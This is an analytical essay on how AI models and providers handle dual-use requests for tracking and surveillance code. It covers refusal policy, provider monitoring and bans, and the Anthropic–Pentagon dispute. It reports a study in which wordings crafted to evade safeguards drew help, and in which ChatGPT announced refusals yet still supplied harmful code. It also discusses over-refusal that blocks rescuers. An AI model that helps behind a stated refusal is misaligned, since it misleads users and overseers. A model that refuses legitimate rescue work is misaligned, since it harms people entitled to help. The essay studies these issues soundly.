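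OpenAI illustrates this with two questions about a spherical bomb with a one-metre radius. If a user only asks for its volume, the model should calculate it. If a user wants help building the bomb and asks for the volume to work out how much explosive to buy, the model should refuse. The formula is widely available, so refusing doesn't directly protect anyone, but OpenAI's reason is that helping would amount to endorsing the plan. A reply that condemns the bomb and then gives the volume also breaks the rule.

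Severity affects the judgment mostly through fixed limits that no customer can lift. OpenAI says its models should never facilitate war crimes, persecution or mass surveillance. For some lesser abuses, such as spam and scams, it relies mainly on other safeguards, because the violation lies in how someone later uses the text. Much misuse of rescue software also happens after the model has helped write it. A function that follows a person in a video may end up in a mass surveillance system, but nothing in its code shows this.

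Another of the 2025 rules, on converting data that a user supplies, is relevant to the code that connects programs in a pipeline. In OpenAI's example, a user uploads a directory of former students and asks for a spreadsheet of their names and phone numbers. The model should comply because it assumes the user is entitled to the file and because reformatting data that someone already holds adds little risk. Converting a detector's list of coordinates for the next program looks like the same kind of task, but it may add more risk if the conversion is what allows that program to act. OpenAI's rule covers only information and does not permit a forbidden action presented as a conversion.

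OpenAI has updated these rules several times since, and it reorganised them on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Under the new version, models should respect firm safety boundaries and account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The Model Spec also has a new part on using conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend.

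In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to an earlier one in philosophy and practice, with the fixed limits unchanged, so the older rules are probably still a fair guide. One addition, which matters for models that control equipment, is that a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real even if the task looks like a simulation. A user therefore can't make a model careless with a drone by calling the flight a test. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about hard cases. A rescue tracker that also serves a border patrol would have been a better example than most.

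Anthropic relies more on explanation. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduces a long document describing the values Anthropic wants its model Claude to have and the reasons for them. Anthropic uses the document in training and says it directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but concedes that Claude might not always live up to it. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue.

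An outsider can easily test whether a model refuses a dual-use request when the user announces a crime. Good judgement is harder to test, but it may be the only way for a model to recognise that three harmless-looking functions together find, follow and report a person.

A model that receives the same words and files from a rescuer and a stalker can't reliably treat them differently, so its answer is in effect a policy for everyone who might send that message. It should choose the reply that would do best across the whole group, given how many senders mean harm, how bad that harm would be and how much the model's help would add.

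### Fifty-five plain requests to ChatGPT

Published guidance shows what a company wants, and a study from October 2026 gives some idea of what a model did. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, wrote 110 requests and put them to ChatGPT's public website between March and May 2026, using the model that a new visitor gets without logging in. The requests fall into seven categories:

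- planning camera and sensor networks
- profiling or locating individuals
- writing surveillance code
- disinformation and censorship
- inferring private facts, such as a person's health
- automated monitoring that scores people and raises alerts
- systems that combine several of these

Half of the requests were worded to get around the model's safeguards. The other 55 stated the task plainly, as an ordinary user might, and are more relevant here. One person read every answer and recorded whether it gave substantial help, whether it mentioned law, policy or ethics, whether it suggested a lawful or more private alternative, and whether it announced a refusal but supplied something harmful anyway.

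ChatGPT gave substantial help with 33 of the 55 plain requests. It mentioned law, policy or ethics in 24 answers and suggested an alternative in 25. It helped with six of the seven requests about camera and sensor networks, but with only two of the seven about automated monitoring and four of the 11 about disinformation and censorship.

Some of these requests could easily have been innocent. An airport, for example, might want to run face recognition on 500 cameras. Others were hard to excuse, including one for hidden microphones in an apartment and one for a daily briefing on journalists and activists with recommended follow-up action. ChatGPT answered those too, and missing context can't explain why, because the user had stated the troubling part.

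The model also helped with all four plain requests for combined systems. Hussain draws on these and eight manipulatively worded requests to conclude that the model failed to recognise how risk adds up when harmless capabilities are combined. Four plain requests are too few to establish that. Still, they described the whole combination, so the model had the information an integrator would have, whereas a supplier sees only one part.

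Hussain developed the requests behind the 60% rate by trial and error and says they were not designed to show how often ChatGPT helps with typical requests. The study did not measure wrongful refusals, so a model that refused every request, including legitimate ones from airports and rescue teams, would have got a perfect score. One person coded the answers, although two AI models that judged the same answers agreed with that person 84.5% to 95.5% of the time. The website did not disclose which version of the model was answering, and OpenAI has since updated ChatGPT's models.

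Hussain recognises much of this problem and argues that scoring answers as "complied" or "refused" can't capture dual use. Face-matching software can unlock a phone, check travellers at a border or watch people covertly, and a score of "complied" doesn't distinguish these uses. Hussain proposes asking how much more an attacker could do with the answer than with information available elsewhere. A skilled surveillance engineer would probably gain little. A less skilled person, or a state with few engineers, might gain a lot if the answer combined scattered information and adapted it to their plan. That is plausible, but the study did not compare ChatGPT's answers with web search results.

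Counting refusals can also make a model look safer than it is. In four cases, all involving the manipulative wording, ChatGPT declined the request but supplied code for a narrower version that Hussain considered harmful. A company that monitored only its refusal rate would have counted these as successes, and two automatic graders from earlier research rated all four answers largely harmless.

### Four ways to reply

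Full help is appropriate for most requests for tracking code, because most people who ask are honest and similar code is easy to find. Full help becomes harder to justify as the possible harm grows, or as the model does more of the work that would otherwise take a team.

A model can also help while suggesting limits on what it builds. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company changed its models' refusal style to "safe completion" in September 2025, expecting this to make answers near a safety boundary more helpful and transparent. Suppose a rescue team wants a tracker that also keeps a permanent record of everyone the drone passes. The model could write the tracker, suggest deleting the tracks of people the team has ruled out, and explain why. A determined user can remove this limit, like most design limits, but it is still worthwhile if it hardly inconveniences honest users.

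The model must make clear what it has left out. Quietly supplying weaker code would be worse than refusing, because a rescue team might rely on a tracker that loses people and never find out why.

OpenAI's 2025 rules forbid a model from asking users about their intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. In the bomb example, asking whether the user really plans to build one counts as an error. OpenAI doesn't explain the ban there, but there is a good argument for it. Asking takes up an honest user's time and may make them feel accused, and it doesn't stop a dishonest user from typing "search and rescue" and getting the code.

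Questions about the system itself are different because the model needs the answers to write the code. A programmer writing a tracker has to know what it should do when it loses sight of someone, and whether a person or another program receives the position. OpenAI's rules allow clarifying questions when the right action depends on the user's goals. The answers also reveal something about the purpose, and a user who lies will get code for the system they described. Someone who falsely claims that a coordinator checks every alert will get a tracker that waits for the coordinator. They would then have to remove that step, though this probably wouldn't take much work.

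Refusal is appropriate when the stated purpose or the output itself crosses a serious limit. The model should briefly explain which part is the problem, so that a user it has misunderstood can correct it. It can also offer to help with any legitimate part of the task that doesn't serve the harmful purpose.

### One request with three destinations

Suppose a detector has marked a person in drone video, and a user asks for code that follows the person and sends their position to another program every two seconds. The three versions of the request below differ only in what the other program does.

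| What receives the position | What happens next | A reasonable reply |
|---|---|---|
| A map on a search coordinator's screen | Volunteers walk to the person | Full help, with a question about what the map should show if the drone loses sight of them |
| A border patrol's dispatch system | Agents drive to the person and detain them | Refusal on an ordinary account; help with limits if the provider has approved the use |
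| A second drone that attacks whatever is at the position | The attack may kill the person | Refusal, including of the tracking code |

The map leaves the decision to a person whose job is to help, and a false alarm means only an unnecessary walk for the volunteers. The model has no reason to ask for proof of identity, which it couldn't check anyway.

The border version is difficult because people disagree about whether such work is harmful. Either way, the public terms of OpenAI and Anthropic restrict this use unless the provider has agreed to it. If the app's instructions mention an approval, the model can't verify it, but it can reasonably give the claim some weight because the provider knows which customers it has approved. It could then write the code so that an officer confirms each alert before anyone drives out.

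Without approval, a model that takes the restriction seriously has to decline to write both the tracker and its connection to the dispatch system. Leaving out only the connection would do little to enforce the restriction, because the connection is the easy part to build. The model can still explain in general terms how tracking software works.

In the attack version, the output triggers an attack without anyone deciding whether the target is a fighter, a prisoner or a farmer. The user might respond to the refusal by asking for the tracker alone, or by saying the project is now about rescue. OpenAI tells its models to lean towards treating earlier messages as still relevant when it is unclear whether the user has changed the subject. A person can change plans within a minute, but more likely the user has changed only the description.

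In many real requests, the code sends the position to an address in a settings file that the model never sees. The three versions then look identical to the model, so full help is the sensible reply to all of them. The model can apply the table's distinctions only when users disclose the destination or leave it visible in the project. Someone planning a murder will try to hide the destination, but a contractor for a border agency has little reason to hide work it considers lawful. Reading the context carefully therefore probably does more to enforce a provider's rules on disputed uses than to stop the worst uses.

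### Wrongful refusals and wrongful help

A model that refuses too readily can delay a search for a missing person. Rescue volunteers often work at night, with no lawyer and no contact at the model's provider, and someone with dementia may not survive until the provider's office opens. Mistaken refusals are hard to count because a volunteer whose request is refused will probably try another tool without reporting it.

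The errors would also fall unevenly. If a model treats the name of a war zone as a reason to refuse, it will refuse nearly every request from a Ukrainian rescue team, because the team always mentions where it works. Such teams also write about shelling, mines and soldiers, since these affect where they can search. Nationality is poor evidence of intent in any case. A request from Iran could come from police looking for protesters or from rescuers looking for earthquake survivors, and a user with bad intentions can claim to be in Colorado.

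Wording can mislead in similar ways. In tracking software, "target" is the normal word for whatever the program follows, and programmers routinely "kill" a process. Someone writing in a second language may say that a team is hunting a man when they mean it is searching for him. If a model reacts to such words, it will give more help to fluent writers who know which ones to avoid, and those writers are likely to include careful wrongdoers.

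There is also a political objection. In March 2026 OpenAI said it doesn't want its models to decide which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society. If they did, a model used by hundreds of millions of people would apply one view of borders, policing and war to all of them. By contrast, an engineer who refuses military work affects one project, and the customer can hire someone else who is willing to do it.

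The argument for suspicion starts with the person under the drone, who has no say in the conversation. The user wants the code and the provider wants the user's business, so neither has a reason to raise the possibility of harm. A model that does the work of several engineers may be the only thing besides the customer that examines the whole project before it runs.

A human engineer who misjudges a client helps one client, but a model that reliably answers a harmful request will answer it for anyone who sends it until the provider notices. That is a reason to be strict about rare but extreme harms, even though most people asking similar questions are innocent.

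Much of the harm from suspicion comes from judging the user. A model can avoid some of it by giving most weight to what the code will do. Code that sends coordinates to a weapon is dangerous, and code that puts them on a rescue map is useful, whatever the user's location or command of English. This won't help when the code doesn't show where the coordinates will go. Splitting a task across several conversations also hides its purpose from the model in each one, and only the provider may be able to compare them.

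## Finding misuse and cutting off access

The company that hosts a model can compare a conversation with other conversations from the same account and with activity on other accounts. If it finds misuse, it can close the account.

### What a provider can see

The provider of a hosted model normally receives every prompt and answer, any files the user uploads, and the parts of a project that a coding agent opens. It also has the customer's sign-up and payment details, and IP addresses that suggest roughly where the user is. These details seldom prove who someone is, because a payment card may belong to a reseller and an IP address can give the wrong location. They are more useful for showing that several accounts are connected.

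Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, describes a case in which this wider view mattered. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes and draft tender documents, probably for Russian government and defence customers. Each request seemed mundane, but the emails to suppliers presented the buyer as an unnamed research organisation, while briefings for the manager's director described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. Anthropic could read both, whereas an exporter checking the order for red flags would have received only the emails.

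Some investigations start with outside information. A tip from OpenAI about users who had returned to its platform led Anthropic to an account that was mass-producing political posts in Kenya. In another case, the work Anthropic saw on a commercial surveillance platform closely matched a brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had found in leaked Colombian military files and described in 2023. Outside information is valuable because the provider usually sees a customer preparing something but seldom sees how it is used.

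### Where the provider sees little

How much a provider can see, and what it can cut off, depends on where the model or data is.

| Arrangement | What the provider can usually see | What it can cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, ordinary account | Prompts, answers, uploaded files, account and payment details | The account |
| Hosted model, with an agreement not to keep content | Account details and the amount of use | The account |
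| Rented cloud storage | Which services the customer uses, how much and where | The services |
| Model installed on a classified network | What the customer chooses to report | New versions and support |
| Downloaded weights | Nothing | Nothing |

One classified case is the Pentagon's use of Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security users, which began in March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that Anthropic cannot view the Pentagon's prompts, and cannot alter or shut down a model once it is in place. Claude Gov gives prompts risk scores, but Anthropic cannot access them. The court called Anthropic's rules for this work "a purely contractual limit" because the company has no technical way to enforce them.

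A provider keeps some influence over an installed copy of its model. Training shapes which requests the model refuses, and the model still refuses them on a network the provider can't see.

### The drone-swarm developers

In mid-May 2026 a small team in Russia began using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write software for a swarm of explosive drones, a project the team called DronDoc or Serafim. According to Anthropic, the drones would share information, keep working together if some failed, and steer into targets using their cameras. A small language model on board would choose whether to attack, observe or return to base. The design let the software select a target and order detonation without a person's approval.

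Much of this could also be useful in a rescue swarm, which would need to share a map and cope with the loss of a drone, but the surrounding material made the purpose plain. The team had trained an image classifier on combat footage from Ukraine and divided what it recognised into "enemy" and "friendly", with Russian systems listed as friendly. The target classes included "person". The team repeatedly used the same strike point in Ukraine's Donetsk region for demonstrations, and its planned missions covered front-line cities. Another component was meant to locate opposing drone operators.

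This project was different because its software sorted people into friends and enemies, and the next step killed whoever the software had selected. A question about coordinates or radio links would have revealed little of this. The label "person" would not have been decisive either, since every rescue detector uses it. Nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that the software could recognise someone who was wounded or surrendering.

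The team had tested the software in simulation, loaded low-level code onto circuit boards and set up small computers of the kind a drone might carry. Anthropic does not report a flight or an attack.

Anthropic found the project while investigating suspected weapons development, and banned accounts associated with the group. It linked nine accounts to the team. Eight had done only ordinary freelance work, so a typical account would have suggested that the group was a small software business, and it was partly that. Anthropic thinks the developers were freelancers, not a state body, and had ties to a regional university. They claimed to have funding from the Russian defence ministry and two state-backed technology programmes, but Anthropic could not verify this.

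It is also unclear whether the project continued. Claude Code had saved its work in the team's own files, so the ban did not remove the existing code, and the team could use another model to extend it. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) repeats Anthropic's account without independent confirmation. The details are specific enough to be credible, but they all come from Anthropic, which was describing its own success.

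This was one of six weapons cases in Anthropic's report, with three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases and that they aren't typical misuse, so we can't use them to estimate how often misuse happens. Their locations also need careful interpretation because Anthropic does not offer Claude in China or Russia. A weapons engineer there breaks its rules simply by using Claude, while an American one may be working under a government contract.

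### A surveillance platform for Mali

Anthropic's surveillance chapter describes one subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, who used Claude for most of the engineering on a system called Lakana 360. The customer was Mali's state intelligence service. The system collected call records, text messages and voice calls from all three national mobile operators, which together have about 25 million SIM cards. It could recognise a person's voice after they changed SIM cards, infer secret meetings and match people against the national biometric register.

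Malian law requires a court order before the disclosure of certain surveillance records. According to Anthropic, the consultant designed the platform to avoid that requirement. One component wrote an intelligence dossier on any phone number an officer entered. At the operator's request, the consultant removed that component's warrant check and let it keep data indefinitely. Anthropic notes that the US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists, but it does not trace any particular detention to Lakana 360.

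Many people would recommend a design limit like the warrant check for such a system, but whoever controlled the code could delete it. Its removal was a clearer sign of trouble than the system's technical functions, and a reviewer who knew to look for changes to legal checks might have noticed it.

Anthropic banned the consultant, but by then the intelligence service was running the platform on its own computers with a local language model. The ban stopped Claude from helping with further engineering but did not affect the system already in use. Claude had helped build the software but had not analysed the intercepted calls, so Anthropic had no later suspicious requests to block.

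### What OpenAI has found

OpenAI has published similar reports since 2024. In February 2025 it described banning accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales material for a tool that monitored social media for protests in Western countries. The users claimed to supply the results to Chinese security services. The tool itself appeared to run on a version of Meta's Llama. As in Mali, the users relied on a hosted model for engineering help and a model outside the provider's control for the surveillance itself.

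OpenAI's October 2025 report described a user, apparently linked to a Chinese government body, who wanted help with a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of journeys by Uyghurs and other people the authorities considered high-risk. OpenAI could see the request, but could not see whether anyone later built the system.

OpenAI and Anthropic each choose which cases to publish. Both have an interest in appearing vigilant, and neither can report misuse it failed to notice. Their overlapping findings are still some evidence that security agencies use chatbots for engineering and paperwork, because the two companies drew on separate records.

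### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. The archive was so large that officers could later listen to calls from people who had not been suspects when they spoke. Sources in the unit said the recordings had helped officers prepare air strikes. The Israeli military said Microsoft had not worked with it on storing or processing data.

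Microsoft had already examined its work for the Israeli military that spring. In May it said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, but that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers or other devices. Its report could therefore be honest even if most of the relevant evidence was on systems it could not inspect.

After the August articles, Microsoft began a new review and hired the law firm Covington & Burling for it. The reviewers used Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents and staff messages. They did not read the unit's files, because Microsoft promises customers that their content is private. On 25 September 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that these records supported parts of the reporting, including details of the Israeli defence ministry's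 use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. Smith said the company did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians anywhere.

Microsoft could therefore check a serious allegation without opening any recordings. It could also have looked at the same records before journalists contacted it, although a large amount of storage is not suspicious in itself. The records could not show which calls an officer played or whether a call led to a strike.

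The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, well before Microsoft acted, and that sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud. Microsoft continued its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity. But its decision showed that a large supplier could withdraw a service from the army of a friendly state, and it gave other cloud companies a specific reason to ask questions if a similar customer wanted to store a similar archive.

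### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic could ban the Russian freelancers without anyone's approval, but when it tried to stop the American military from using its AI for fully autonomous killing, the government banned Anthropic.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked for terms permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

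Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law had not anticipated how much AI could learn about Americans. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met him on 24 February 2026. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk to national security, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

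Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. He also said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal notice arrived on 4 March. That day, the Pentagon official leading the negotiations emailed Amodei about new contract wording and said "we are very close here".

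### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" designation in courts in California and Washington on 9 March because the designation rested on two laws. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that Judge Rita Lin in California sided with the company on 26 March, but the appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the designation under the other law. The Washington judges weighed the financial harm to one company against interference with military supplies during an active conflict.

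Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand, and had misused a law aimed at adversaries who might sabotage military systems. The government's whole case rested on a four-page memorandum, and its lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Lin also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

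The appeals court reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on supply-chain security. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Claude had more than once refused tasks that government users wanted, and there had been a dispute about whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation. The majority concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because of the company's opinions on regulation.

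The courts were partly describing different risks. Lin asked whether Anthropic might sabotage its model, and there was very little evidence for that, since the company could not access a model once it was installed. The appeals court was also concerned that a model might refuse an order because its maker had trained it to, which could happen without any bad intent. The Pentagon can test for refusals before it installs a model, as it does for other faults, but no test covers every order a commander might give.

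The Pentagon's description of the overseas operation goes further than the record supports. An unnamed Anthropic executive made a comment to a software supplier that officials understood as questioning Claude's use in the operation. The California record contains no sign that Anthropic tried to stop anything, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises the company's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when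 Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. On that date, Lin's order still blocked the wider measures, but the military exclusion under the 2018 law remained in force.

### Who should set the limits

The government's position is that elected leaders and the law decide how an army fights, and that a supplier should not add its own rules. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that keeping control over lawful uses of an essential system creates uncertainty in operations. Amodei is not an elected official, and if every supplier of software, fuel and engines had its own list of acceptable missions, a commander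 would need legal advice to know what equipment was available.

The Pentagon also denied wanting the uses in dispute. A spokesman quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. Even so, a written ban could have restricted the department, because the two sides might have disagreed about what counted as mass surveillance. The Pentagon did not want to negotiate that with a supplier in the middle of a war.

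Anthropic's argument starts from a company's ordinary freedom to decline a sale. A company that believes its product will fail at a task, and that the failure could kill people, has good reason not to supply it for that task. Amodei accepted that the government makes military decisions and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The law may also permit things it was never written to address. If officials can lawfully buy or collect many separate records about people, using a model to combine them may produce something close to mass surveillance without anyone breaking a law.

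A supplier should be able to refuse a government, and the government should be able to end the contract and buy from someone else. Whether the government may also punish the supplier for refusing is a harder question, because suppliers who expect punishment will keep their doubts to themselves. Lin thought the government had punished a refusal, but the appeals court did not.

The wording also matters less than either side implied. Amodei privately dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's rival agreement as "safety theater", but Anthropic could not have checked whether the Pentagon kept to Anthropic's own two limits. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) raised the problem of ensuring that the Pentagon complied with agreed terms before the dispute became a ban. A written limit still gives military lawyers something to cite and a worried officer grounds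 for a complaint, but it would be more effective if someone with security clearance could inspect how the military uses the model.

### What the contracts contain

The Pentagon's agreements with its AI suppliers became partly public in September 2026. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. They include July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting", and all four contracts provide for the company and the Pentagon to share information with each other.

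The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports that, under another clause, the companies would predict risks from their upcoming models. These suppliers were therefore much closer to their customer than a firm that sells a program and has no further contact with the buyer. They could not see individual uses, but they would find it hard to argue that they did not know the general purpose.

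The most disputed passage calls for models with "minimal refusal rates" for national security work. It appears in a document about OpenAI, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI says the passage comes from a draft, that the company rejected the wording, and that the signed contract does not contain it. A government lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the final contract, withdrew that statement within hours, and later said the document was not the final version. The Pentagon says no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase. The corresponding section of the later agreement for classified networks is blacked out, so the public can't see what replaced the passage.

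Even a draft shows that the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals, which has an innocent explanation as well as a worrying one. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. A specialist customer can need fewer refusals for the same reason that a rescue team does. But the same change could also remove a refusal to help with an unlawful strike, and the published text doesn't limit which refusals the Pentagon wanted to reduce.

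The Pentagon still has other AI suppliers after Anthropic's exclusion. OpenAI signed its expanded agreement on 27 February, the day of the announcement about Anthropic. PYMNTS's *Pentagon Links With 7 AI Giants After Anthropic Dispute* reports agreements with seven companies, which the Pentagon said would keep it from depending on any one of them. In such a market, the Pentagon can easily replace a single supplier that limits how its AI is used, but this would be much harder if several suppliers insisted on the same limit.

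### What a ban achieves

A ban takes away help that some users rely on heavily. One group in Anthropic's report, based in northern Yemen, test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why. Losing the account then could delay a small team that used the model in place of engineers. Anthropic banned the group, but the group had already built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

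How long a ban delays someone depends on the next best model they can use. A China-based researcher who used Claude to build software for choosing air-defence targets was already running a separate model on an internal network. Judging by how the downloadable model Kimi K3 did in Anthropic's tests, a ban probably causes little delay for someone linking social media accounts, but a longer one for someone programming a drone. The provider also permanently loses the ability to monitor a user who moves to a downloaded model.

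Investigators who find misuse face a difficult choice about when to close the account. Closing it immediately prevents further help, but they learn less about the project and the people behind it. If they keep watching, they may identify the customer or find other accounts, but the model continues to help the project in the meantime. When a weapon is close to use, the case for closing the account at once seems much stronger.

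Even when a provider finds misuse late, its records may still be useful as evidence. They can include a user's own statement of what a system is for, whereas prosecutors in the cases of Tesch and van Anraat had to establish purpose from witnesses and circumstances. Anthropic shares some findings with governments and other companies, and published details let outsiders recognise the same group elsewhere. But the people accused in a provider's report usually have no hearing, and readers can seldom examine the conversations behind it.

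There is little evidence that bans deter determined users. The biology chapter of Anthropic's report describes an operator who regained access within days. A company that sells surveillance products under its own name has more to lose from exposure, and so does a contractor who needs cloud services and banks. For an intelligence service with its own computers, a ban is probably just an inconvenience.

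Mistaken bans can seriously harm rescuers. A Ukrainian team that uses drones to search for wounded people might upload footage from the front, maps of Donetsk and a list of Russian vehicles to avoid. Those files would resemble the drone-swarm project's in several ways. A ban could disable every tool the team had built on its account in the middle of a search, whereas a refusal would withhold only one answer. Providers could reduce this risk by having a person review the next step in the pipeline before closing an account, and by answering urgent appeals at night.

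### The privacy cost of closer monitoring

Better detection usually means that staff read more of what customers write. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 100 are being misused, and its software flags 80 of those along with 0.2% of the rest:

- misused accounts flagged: 80
- other accounts flagged: 999,900 × 0.002 ≈ 2,000
- innocent accounts opened for each misused one found: 2,000 / 80 = 25

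These figures are invented, but any search for something rare has the same problem. A rescue team's account might contain a missing person's medical history, phone records and last messages to their family. The team may have had good reason to share these with a model, but the missing person never agreed to let a software company's employees read them.

Providers can do some monitoring without reading as much customer content. Microsoft's review used bills and internal messages, and a provider could examine an account's pattern of use before anyone opens a conversation. It could also limit who may read flagged material, record each time they do so, and delete the material when they find nothing wrong. On classified networks, where the provider should not be reading prompts, the military's own inspectors could review the risk scores that Claude Gov already records. The government would still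 do the checking, but the inspectors would have more information than anyone outside the chain of command appears to have now.

Keeping prompts for longer would help investigators who learn of a case months later, as Microsoft did from the press. But it would also create an archive of what millions of people asked, including lawyers, journalists and aid workers in dangerous places. A government could demand the archive, or hackers could copy it, as happened with the Red Cross's records of missing people.
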